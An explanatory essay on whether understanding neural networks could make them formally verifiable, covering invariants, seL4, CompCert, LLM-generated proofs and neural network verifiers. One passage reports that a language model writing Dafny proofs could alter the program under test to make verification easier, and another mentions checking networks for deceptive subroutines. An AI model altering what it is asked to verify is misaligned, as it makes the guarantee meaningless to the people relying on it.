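# Verifying neural networks by understanding them, compared with verifying ordinary software

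## What would it mean to reduce verification to understanding?

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a computer system meets a precise specification on every input the specification covers. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, operating system kernels, pacemakers and flight control software. People designed those systems, and a proof about one of them usually follows the designer's reasons for expecting it to work. Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, come from training on data, so no designer has such reasons for a proof to follow. Some researchers hope that people who work out how a trained network does its job could then prove things about it, much as they do for ordinary code. Others doubt that even very good understanding would be enough.

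### Testing and proof

To find the largest number in a list, a programmer would write a loop that stores the first number, goes through the rest, and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. The programmer could test the program by running it on some lists and checking the answers. A thousand correct answers on random lists would make a common fault unlikely, but the program could still fail on lists nobody tried.

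A proof has to start from a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do, and on which inputs. For the list task, the specification could be that, given any non-empty list of whole numbers, the output is a member of the list and no member is larger. Without the first condition, a program that always printed 63 would pass on lists of numbers from 0 to 63. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes specifications as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. In his toy example, a function adds 1 to x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The input x = 0.1 is a counterexample because the result is 1.1.

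Testing can find a counterexample, but it can prove that none exists only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. A computer can easily try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four integers from 0 to 63, and if every list passes, the test is a proof. There are about 10³⁶ lists of twenty such integers, which is too many to try.

A verifier is a program that looks for proofs of this kind. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify a true one. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as excluding missed violations but allowing false alarms. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so people also ask whether a verifier is complete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that returns either a proof or a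 counterexample for any network in finite time, but that time can be impractically long.

### A network is a program that nobody wrote

Albarghouthi points out that neural networks are programs, though he calls them ugly ones. In his simplest example, a network takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. That last step, max(0, ·), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The multiplier 2 is a weight, and the value a neuron produces on a particular input is its activation. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, with each layer taking in the activations of the layer before, and large language models have billions of weights. Even in a network that large, one pass is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, in an order fixed by the design. It contains no open-ended loops, so anyone can work out how many steps a pass will take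 without running it. In this one respect, networks are easier to verify than ordinary programs, where it can be hard to prove that a loop ever stops.

Anyone who has the file of weights can read every number in it, but the file contains no reason for any of them. A programmer writes a loop to find the largest number in a list that way because, if the stored number is always the largest so far, it will be the largest overall when the list ends. Training only adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the outputs fit the examples better. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual picture of networks as programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation".

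The list task exists in this form as well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformer is the design behind language models. It breaks its input into tokens (pieces of text, or here the four numbers), represents each token as a vector, and updates the vectors block by block. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a block of a typical language model as two additions to the matrix H of all these vectors:

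H′ = H + Attn(H), and then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

Attn stands for attention, which mixes information across tokens. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, ordinary layers of neurons that process each token separately. The list transformers have one attention step and no MLP. Each produces a score for each of the 64 possible answers and picks the answer with the highest score. The input tokens are labels that don't indicate that 41 is more than 40, so each transformer also had to learn the ordering during training.

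The 151 networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. A network with that accuracy gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong, so it doesn't meet the specification of the written program, and no one can prove that it does. At most, one can prove a lower bound on the share of lists it answers correctly.

For most learned tasks, such as recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, nobody can state mathematically what a correct result is. Albarghouthi notes that this is the reason for using a learned system. He therefore considers full correctness an unrealistic goal and turns to partial properties, for example that a slightly brighter photograph of a dog still gets the label "dog". Cordeiro and colleagues give the general form of such properties: for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds, where f is the network, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. "Every input"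 includes inputs that are in no data set, so good results on data cannot prove that a property holds.

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for these missing reasons, in which researchers try to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the aim as a complete specification of that computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal outline of a program. Individual neurons are poor units for this because many of them fire for unrelated inputs, as Ladner and Althoff explain. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is the part of a network that they think produces one behaviour. In large models, they often read the features off a replacement network, a simpler and more readable network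 trained to imitate part of the original. The quality of the reading is limited by its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation, circuit or replacement matches what the original computes.

The explanation for the list transformers is short. Gross and colleagues found that the attention step gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output.

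### Where the question came from

The link between understanding a system and verifying it predates current neural networks. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, summarised what he called one common view in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. In this view, testing a black box gives some confidence, but people who can inspect how a system works can also check it in other ways, including formal verification. Unfortunately, the most useful AI methods tend to be the least open to inspection. Formal verification had become established in hardware, especially after a division fault in Intel's chips cost the company $500 million. It also seemed to suit logic-based AI, because each rule in such a system has an exact meaning. Neural networks were the opposite case, because people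 could read the weights but learn almost nothing from them about how the network worked. Muehlhauser also mentioned work on extracting human-readable rules from a network so that engineers could run a formal safety analysis on the rules. He judged those methods primitive, but they already used an explanation of the network as the basis for a proof.

One of his caveats to the view still holds. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic model with two hundred nodes, but he questioned whether 100,000 rules would be easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. A system can be too large for anyone to understand even if every part of it is readable.

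In June 2018, Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley made the idea more precise in a post announced by CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that take a trained network and return pseudocode for the algorithm inside it. The pseudocode could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided that each step broke down into smaller ones, until what remained was a piece of the network that a person could work through with pen and paper within an hour. Putting the pieces back together had to give the original network, or something so close that the difference was irrelevant. If the result was only close, he thought developers should probably deploy the reconstruction, since that was what they had explained. The steps also had to be meaningful, because splitting a 256-layer network into "the first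 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone understand it. Before deploying a system, developers could use such tools to look for a subroutine that deceives people.

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, doubted that people could understand a powerful network well enough to verify it. He had once rewritten other people's code from scratch because he could not find the bug in it, and he expected that a powerful network, read as pseudocode, would have too many modules and interactions for any team to follow. Filan answered that training might favour understandable networks by penalising a simple quantity that correlates with being hard to understand. Neither had evidence from large networks at the time.

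Filan's proposal was about reading networks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably safe systems* (2023) and aimed for proof. They proposed converting what a network has learned into ordinary code that a machine can verify, then running that code instead of the network. They expected no loss of performance if this succeeded.

In 2019, Filan argued that verification and transparency are "sort of the same", because both are meant to help people find out facts about a system. But he thought the procedures differ. In verification, a user states a proposition and a program tries to prove or refute it. Transparency gives the user an object to study, such as source code or a picture of what activates a neuron, which makes many propositions easier to settle, including some that the user thinks of only while studying it. Some things, such as type signatures, serve both purposes.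 They declare what kind of data each function in a program takes and returns, which lets a compiler rule out certain errors and helps a human reader understand what the function is for.

One reader replied that these examples only support a weaker conclusion, that transparency *enables* verification. Filan pointed out that he had written "sort of" and added that verification also helps transparency, since someone who proves enough properties of a system ends up with a view of how it works. The reader's logic seems right, because a person can study an explanation and become convinced of something false with no way of noticing, whereas a sound verifier cannot certify a falsehood. Another reader concluded that more transparency makes verification easier and that stronger verification reduces the need for transparency.

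The exchange about types also showed that type checkers reject some harmless programs. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers, and tries to divide one word by another if it finds one. If the hypothesis is true, the division never happens and the program is harmless, but a type checker will still reject it. Programmers accept such false alarms and write their code in a form the checker can handle. Ordinary training does not constrain a neural network to a form that a verifier can handle.

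### Three claims

Computer scientists say that problem A reduces to problem B when anyone who can solve B can also solve A with little extra work. Reducing verification to understanding in this sense requires two claims, that a proof about a network follows from understanding it and that producing the proof takes little extra work. People often add a third claim, that there is no other way to get the proof, but a reduction does not require it.

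According to the sufficiency claim, whoever fully understands a network can prove how it behaves. This is true by definition if full understanding requires being able to prove things about the network, so the claim needs a separate test of understanding. Interpretability researchers test an explanation by removing or overwriting the parts of the network it leaves out and checking whether performance holds up. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a harsher version of this test, in which the leftover parts take whatever values do the most damage. The parts that an explanation leaves out, and that a proof must assume the worst about, are the explanation's error term. The claim gains support if explanations that pass the ordinary test also yield proofs with guarantees close to the network's real performance, and loses support if a network that people understand well by that test allows only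 guarantees that rule out almost nothing. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit doing theoretical work on AI safety, shares the hope behind the claim but calls provable guarantees unworkable for large networks.

The necessity claim is that no proof about a large network is possible with a feasible amount of computation unless we understand the network. The limit on computation is needed because trying all 16.8 million lists settles any question about a list transformer's outputs without requiring any idea of how it works. Gross and colleagues come close to the claim, for their small networks, when they report that "shorter proofs seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". Evidence for the claim can accumulate but not prove it, as one method after another that ignores the meaning of the internals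 comes to need too much computation on bigger networks. A single good counterexample would refute it. This would be a mechanically calculated certificate for a property of a large network that people care about, which left everyone as ignorant of the network's workings as before. Proving that a network always outputs a number between 0 and 1 would not count, since that may follow from the formula of its last step.

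The cost claim is that once people understand a network, proving its behaviour takes about as much effort as proving that of comparable software. For the list transformer, the comparable software is a loop of a few lines. For a language model there is no such program, and the nearest thing would be the pseudocode that Filan asked for, however long that turned out to be. Being as easy to verify as software is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A 1995 article quoted by Muehlhauser reports that engineers applied formal methods to only about a tenth of CICS, an IBM system often cited as a major success for those methods. The claim would gain support if someone extracted a program from a network, verified it with ordinary effort, and then bounded the difference between the program and the network with little extra work. It would fail if bounding that difference took far more work than verifying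 the program. The claim covers only the work done after people understand the network, so it could be true even if reaching that understanding took too much work for a proof to be feasible.

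## Why can people prove things about software they wrote?

### One loop, proved in full

The program that finds the largest number in a list needs only a few lines. Here n is the length of the list and i counts the items that the program has read:

```
m := item 1
i := 1
while i < n:
    if item i+1 > m:  m := item i+1
    i := i + 1
return m
```

As before, the result must be a member of the list, and no member may be larger. To prove that the program meets this specification, a person needs one invariant, that m is the largest of the first i items. An invariant is a statement that stays true at every step of a program (here, every pass through the loop) and is used to prove the program's result. The proof requires three checks.

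1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point i is 1 and m is the first item, which is the largest of the first one items.
2. Each pass keeps it true. Suppose m is the largest of the first i items, and the next item is x. If x is larger than m, it is also larger than everything before it, and the program stores it. If x is not larger, m is still the largest and the program leaves it alone. Either way, m is now the largest of the first i + 1 items, and i goes up by one to match.
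3. It is enough at the end. The loop stops when i = n. The first n items are the whole list, so m is the largest number in it.

This shows that the answer is right if the loop stops. It does stop, because n − i falls by one on every pass and never goes below zero. Computer scientists call such a quantity a variant.

The argument doesn't depend on how long the list is or which numbers are in it, so it covers lists of four numbers, twenty numbers or any greater length. With numbers from 0 to 63, each extra item multiplies the work of exhaustive testing by 64, while the proof still takes three short checks. The second check is about an arbitrary pass through the loop, so doing it once covers every pass in every run.

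The method dates from the 1960s. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flow of control, which had to hold whenever the program took that connection. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out axioms and rules of inference for proofs about programs. In the notation that now bears his name, {A} S {B} means that if A holds before the instructions S run, and S finishes, then B holds afterwards. The rule for loops is:

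from {P} Init {Inv} and {Inv and not Exit} Body {Inv}, conclude {P} loop {Inv and Exit}

P is the precondition (the list is not empty), Init is the first two lines of the program, Body is the inside of the loop, and Exit is the condition i = n. The two premises are the first two checks above. The third check is that Inv and Exit together imply the specification.

Once someone has supplied the invariant, a computer can often complete the proof automatically. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In *maximum.dfy*, an example file from the copy of Dafny in the Linux distribution Debian, the programmer specifies the result in two lines and gives the invariant in three, one of which only requires that the position in the list never runs past the end. The verifier can then check the program without further input. Dafny also automatically proves the file's lemma that any two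 numbers meeting the specification for the same list must be equal, so the specification allows only one answer for each list.

The hard part is finding a useful invariant, since many statements stay true while a loop runs but are of little use. For example, "m is a member of the list" passes the first two checks, but at the end it gives only half of the specification. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) studied 21 algorithms in *Loop invariants* and found that the invariants follow a few standard patterns, each a way of generalizing the specification. The list program's specification requires m to be the largest of items 1 to n, and replacing the fixed n with the changing i gives the invariant. Furia and colleagues mention the view that nobody can understand a loop without knowing its invariant, and they suggest that programmers who have never heard the word rely on an intuitive version of it.

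The invariant depends on the program as well as the specification. Another program in the same collection finds the largest number by comparing the items at the two ends of the list, dropping the smaller one, and repeating until one item is left. The specification is the same as before, but the invariant can't refer to "the largest so far" because the program doesn't store one. Instead, the invariant is that the largest number in the whole list is still somewhere in the part that remains. In both programs, the invariant is the programmer's reason for expecting the program to work, written precisely enough for a machine to check, but the transformers trained on the same task came with no such reason.

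If the reason is wrong, a check fails. Suppose the programmer starts with m := 0 and i := 0, so that the loop reads every item. The program gives the right answer for any list with at least one number that is zero or greater, so it would probably pass ordinary tests. But for the list (−3, −7) it returns 0 instead of −3. A verifier would reject the invariant at the first check, because 0 may not be in the list.

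A correct proof can also miss a fault if its author left something out of the mathematical model. Binary search looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch where the item could be. A programmer can compute the middle of the stretch from i to j as (i + j)/2 or i + (j − i)/2, rounding down. The two formulas are equal for mathematical integers, so a proof about those integers works for both. But a computer's integers have a maximum size, and Furia and colleagues point out that i + j can exceed it even when the midpoint would fit.

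### What no verifier can do

No verifier can determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt on that input. Deciding this is called the halting problem. Suppose a program H could do it. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

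Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything people want to know about programs. If a property depends only on the results a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The list task shows why. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program returns the largest member of any non-empty list. For any program p and input x, we could write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs the six lines above on its list. The new program is correct if p halts on x and never returns anything otherwise, so checking it with the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

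The theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, so people can still prove that a particular program is correct. Sound verifiers are also possible, since they may reject some correct programs. If Dafny cannot complete a check, the programmer can add an invariant or rewrite the loop. In practice, no one needs the awkward program in the previous paragraph.

Rice's theorem also doesn't explain why neural networks are hard to verify. A forward pass always ends, and a network with a fixed input size, running on a real computer, has finitely many possible inputs. Checking every input is therefore possible in principle, but it would take too much computation.

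### A short program that nobody can verify

This loop starts from any positive whole number n:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:  n := n / 2
    else:          n := 3n + 1
```

Starting from 6, n takes the values 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the loop stops. Starting from 27, the loop takes 111 steps and n climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops for every starting number. Computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to at least 2⁶⁸, about 3 × 10²⁰, but nobody has proved it.

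Part of the proof is easy. "n is a positive whole number" is an invariant, and it follows that if the loop stops, n is 1. The proof still needs a variant, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Nobody has found one, and n itself won't work because it goes up whenever it is odd. A person wrote the loop, it is shorter than the list program, and anyone can follow each instruction. But nobody knows a reason why it should always stop, and a proof would have to state that reason.

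A programmer who needed something like this loop in a verified system could add a counter and make the program report failure after a million passes. A proof that it stops would then take one line. The specification would be weaker, since the program might report failure on some inputs, but people could prove that the program meets it.

Working software sometimes relies on methods that nobody can yet justify. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, cite the numerical algorithm Reverse Cuthill–McKee. Engineers used it for years, knowing from laboratory tests and field trials that it was far better than the plain Cuthill–McKee algorithm but unable to prove it. People who deploy a neural network today are in much the same position, except that far more of the system is unexplained.

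### What proofs of real software have cost

The standard example of a large success is seL4, an operating system kernel. The kernel is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that their kernel's C code always behaves as a more abstract description of it requires. This includes never crashing or entering an infinite loop.

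They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. A more detailed version, which they translated automatically from a prototype written in Haskell, contains the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. They proved that the detailed version conforms to the abstract one and that the C code conforms to the detailed one. They wrote the proofs by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step.

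The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, with its libraries, has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into work specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years. The kernel and proof together would then take about twice the effort that a standard estimating tool gave for building seL4 with no assurance. They also compared their costs with those of high-grade security certification, which by an industry rule of thumb would have cost $87 million and given a weaker guarantee.

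The first of the two proofs took 8 person-years, with 80 percent of that spent establishing invariants and 20 percent showing that the two descriptions matched. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of them complicated and most of them connected to each other. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Another is that if object x refers to object y, there is a way to get from y back to x, which the kernel relies on when it deletes things. An invariant about one data structure must still hold after every operation in the kernel, even unrelated ones, because any operation could overwrite the wrong piece of memory.

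The team also designed the kernel to make proofs about it possible. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off, so events can happen in far fewer orders. It leaves decisions about how to allocate memory to programs outside the kernel, so the proof only has to cover the mechanism for carrying them out. These choices slowed the kernel only slightly. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel, although the fast message-passing code had not yet been verified in 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, added a proof for that code.

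Verification found many faults that use had missed. Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had found 16 defects in the code. Work on the proof found another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The guarantee has limits. Klein and colleagues state that they assumed the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains the proofs, counted 7,500 lines of verified C and 1,200 lines of unverified assembly and start-up code. The group has since removed some of the assumptions. According to the group's *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the proofs now extend to the binary code that the processor runs, high-level security properties and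 several kinds of hardware.

Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this with CompCert, a compiler for most of C. They wrote it largely in the proof assistant Coq and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2009, Leroy estimated that the work took three person-years and about 42,000 lines of Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers on large numbers of random programs. They found errors in the other compilers' optimising stages, which rewrite code to run faster, but the only errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

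### An objection from 1979

Thirty years before seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that projects like it would fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and another mathematician found the flaw eleven years later. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verifications never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", which the programmer could only take on faith.

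They also thought that verification would not scale up from textbook algorithms to large commercial systems, which are mostly special cases, patches, user interfaces and error messages. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original, and such systems change constantly. Finally, they argued that the requirements for a program start out informal. Someone has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the translation is correct.

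Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, welcomed the article in a *Letter to the Editor*, thanking the journal for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The journal also printed a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport as a rebuttal, although he had meant it as a plea for the journal to stop publishing algorithms without any argument that they work. Looking back, Lamport wrote that the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions from them. In his view, it offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and a naive version of verification that few serious people should have defended.

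seL4 and CompCert are a better reply than either letter. De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had verified a single working system, and they doubted that anyone ever would. People now have. The proof of seL4 is as unreadable as they predicted, at 23 lines for each line of C, but this matters less than they thought because nobody needs to read it. Isabelle can write out its proofs in a form that a small, independent program can check. People then have to trust the checker, which is short enough to examine, and they have to read the specification.

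The work needed to re-verify seL4 after a change has varied widely. The team once added a kernel request that combined several existing ones. It took a day to write and less than a week to prove correct, so a modified program can be much easier to verify than the original. Another change altered less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions that many invariants depended on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. A company that made changes like the second one every month could not afford to keep its proofs up to date.

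The argument about specifications still applies. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to spot. That is a good reply for a kernel, where engineers can state fairly exactly what each operation should do. It would be much weaker for the railway payroll, where the specification might be nearly as long as the program.

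### Proofs written by language models

Verifying seL4 took a lot of skilled people's time, and language models can now do some of the same work. They are well suited to it because the verifier rejects any proof that doesn't hold up, so a model can propose wrong invariants without compromising the result.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean (a proof assistant that mathematicians also use). The problems differ between the three languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but Dafny's automatic solver probably explains part of the gap, because it fills in steps that a Lean user often has to supply. Adding a description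 in plain English did not help much. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

The software around the model also affects how often it produces correct proofs. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with specifications. The model had to supply the invariants and other annotations that the verifier needs. With their additions, it produced correct proofs for 86 percent of the programs, 16 percentage points more than on its own. One addition retrieves general proof strategies, another removes unnecessary invariants, and a third stops the model from altering the program, which it could otherwise do to make verification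 easier. They also trained two much smaller models on the larger models' attempts, and these reached 68 and 70 percent.

These are mostly small programs. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), the textbook tasks in two earlier Dafny benchmarks average 19 lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) adds that code has far fewer benchmarks than mathematics, and that many of the code benchmarks are small or tied to one verifier. In seL4, every operation in the kernel had to preserve each of 150 invariants. A high success rate on loops that a student could write is weak evidence about a system like that. Still, models have become good at finding invariants, and invariants took up more than 6 of the 8 person-years in the first seL4 proof. If models could find them in a program of that size, the largest part of the work would shrink,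 and repairing proofs after each change would probably take less work too.

The specification would still have to be right. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) starts from a description of an algorithm and uses language models to develop the specification, program, invariants and proof. If the model misunderstands the description, the verifier can accept a valid proof that the program meets the wrong specification, so a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it is what they wanted.

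Easier proofs would help anyone who wants to replace a learned system with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. But if language models reduce the effort of proving things about software, the effort for a network that people understand has to fall by as much for the claim comparing the two to remain true.

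## What can be proved about a network without understanding it?

Most proofs about neural networks come from verifiers that don't use any information about what the neurons stand for. They treat the network as a long formula and search for an input that gives a forbidden result. If the necessity claim is right and large networks can't be verified without understanding them, this approach must fail on those networks, so it matters how large a network it has handled so far.

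### The verification query

The verifier receives a network f, a region of inputs X and a region of forbidden outputs U, and has to determine whether any input x in X has its output f(x) in U. Elboher, Isac and colleagues call this a verification query in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Any such input is a counterexample and makes the query satisfiable (SAT). If there is none, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the network has the desired property on all of X.

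In one common query, researchers check whether small changes to a picture can alter the label "dog" that an image classifier gives it. X contains every picture in which each colour value differs from the original by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. U contains every output in which a label other than "dog" has the highest score. An UNSAT answer means that no change this small can alter the label. Researchers call this property local robustness because it covers only pictures close to the original. Even for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, X contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures, too many to test one by one.

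The query doesn't mention features or circuits. To write a query, a person needs to know what the network should do, but not how it does it.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property they checked was that the network never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

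Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, its weighted input z and its output a. The equations for z are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle them. The rule a = max(0, z) isn't linear, so Reluplex leaves it out at first. It finds values that satisfy the linear part, then repairs the neurons that break the rule, one at a time. If it keeps having to repair the same neuron, it splits the problem into two cases, one where z is at least 0 and a = z, and one where z is at most 0 and a = 0. The rule is linear in both cases. If no case has a solution, the query is UNSAT.

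These queries are now a standard test for verifiers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the organisers gave each tool 116 seconds for each of the 186 queries. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Hardware has also improved since 2017, so better methods explain only part of the gain.

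### Why some queries are hard for every method

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can be much harder. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A method that decided every case quickly could therefore be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have failed to solve efficiently for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

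The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 are neither true nor false, and a second output is there to exclude them. For each variable it adds ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that answered all such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

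One layer of neurons is enough for this, with one neuron for each clause and two for each variable. The competition includes 100 networks of this size, built from random formulas that have up to 100 variables and whose answers the organisers know in advance. Four tools solved all 100 networks. NP-completeness means that some queries will probably always take too long, but we can't tell from it which ones, or whether trained networks produce many of them. It is a milder obstacle than Rice's theorem, because complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist and are only sometimes too slow.

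### Bounds and cases

The best current verifiers combine two techniques, and a network with one input can illustrate both. The input x lies between −1 and 1. Two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output y is the first neuron's value minus the second's, so y is always 0. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.1.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Here both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that their difference lies between −1 and 1. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method bounds each neuron separately and ignores the relation between them. It allows for one neuron being 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen because both have the same input.

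Verifiers can keep part of that relation by using straight lines in x as limits instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2 and never less than x/2. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and in the same way y ≥ −1/2. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, but the choice matters, since a slope of 0 or 1 would only give y ≤ 1. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes automatically.

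Splitting into cases removes the remaining error. If x is at least 0, both neurons equal x, so y = x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both neurons are 0, so y is 0 again. This works only if the verifier treats the neurons as functions of x. With plain intervals, when x is between 0 and 1, the verifier would still only know that each neuron is between 0 and 1, and that y is between −1 and 1. Cutting this range of x into ten equal pieces would be enough to prove y ≤ 0.1. But ten pieces for each input means 100,000 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour picture.

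Branch and bound repeats these two steps. The verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle the query, it picks an undecided neuron, meaning one whose weighted sum could be positive or negative. It splits the query into two cases, one for each sign, computes new bounds for each, and drops any case it has proved. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were undecided, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so verifiers rely on deciding most neurons early and dropping most cases long before the last split.

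The order of the splits can make an enormous difference. Someone could build a network by hand for the list task from steps of the form

m := m + ReLU(x − m)

where m is the largest number so far and x is the next one. This has the same effect as the "if" line in the loop. For a list of twenty numbers there are 19 such steps, and all 19 neurons are undecided. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output is always a member of the list. If it splits on the first neuron, then the second, and so on, it can't tell which number the output equals until it reaches the last neuron, so it goes through 2¹⁹ = 524,288 cases. If it starts from the last neuron, it needs only 20. When that neuron is active, the output is the last number, whatever happened before. When it isn't, the output is the previous m, and the same argument applies one step earlier. A verifier could hit on this order through a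 general rule for choosing neurons, without any representation of the fact that the network finds a maximum.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

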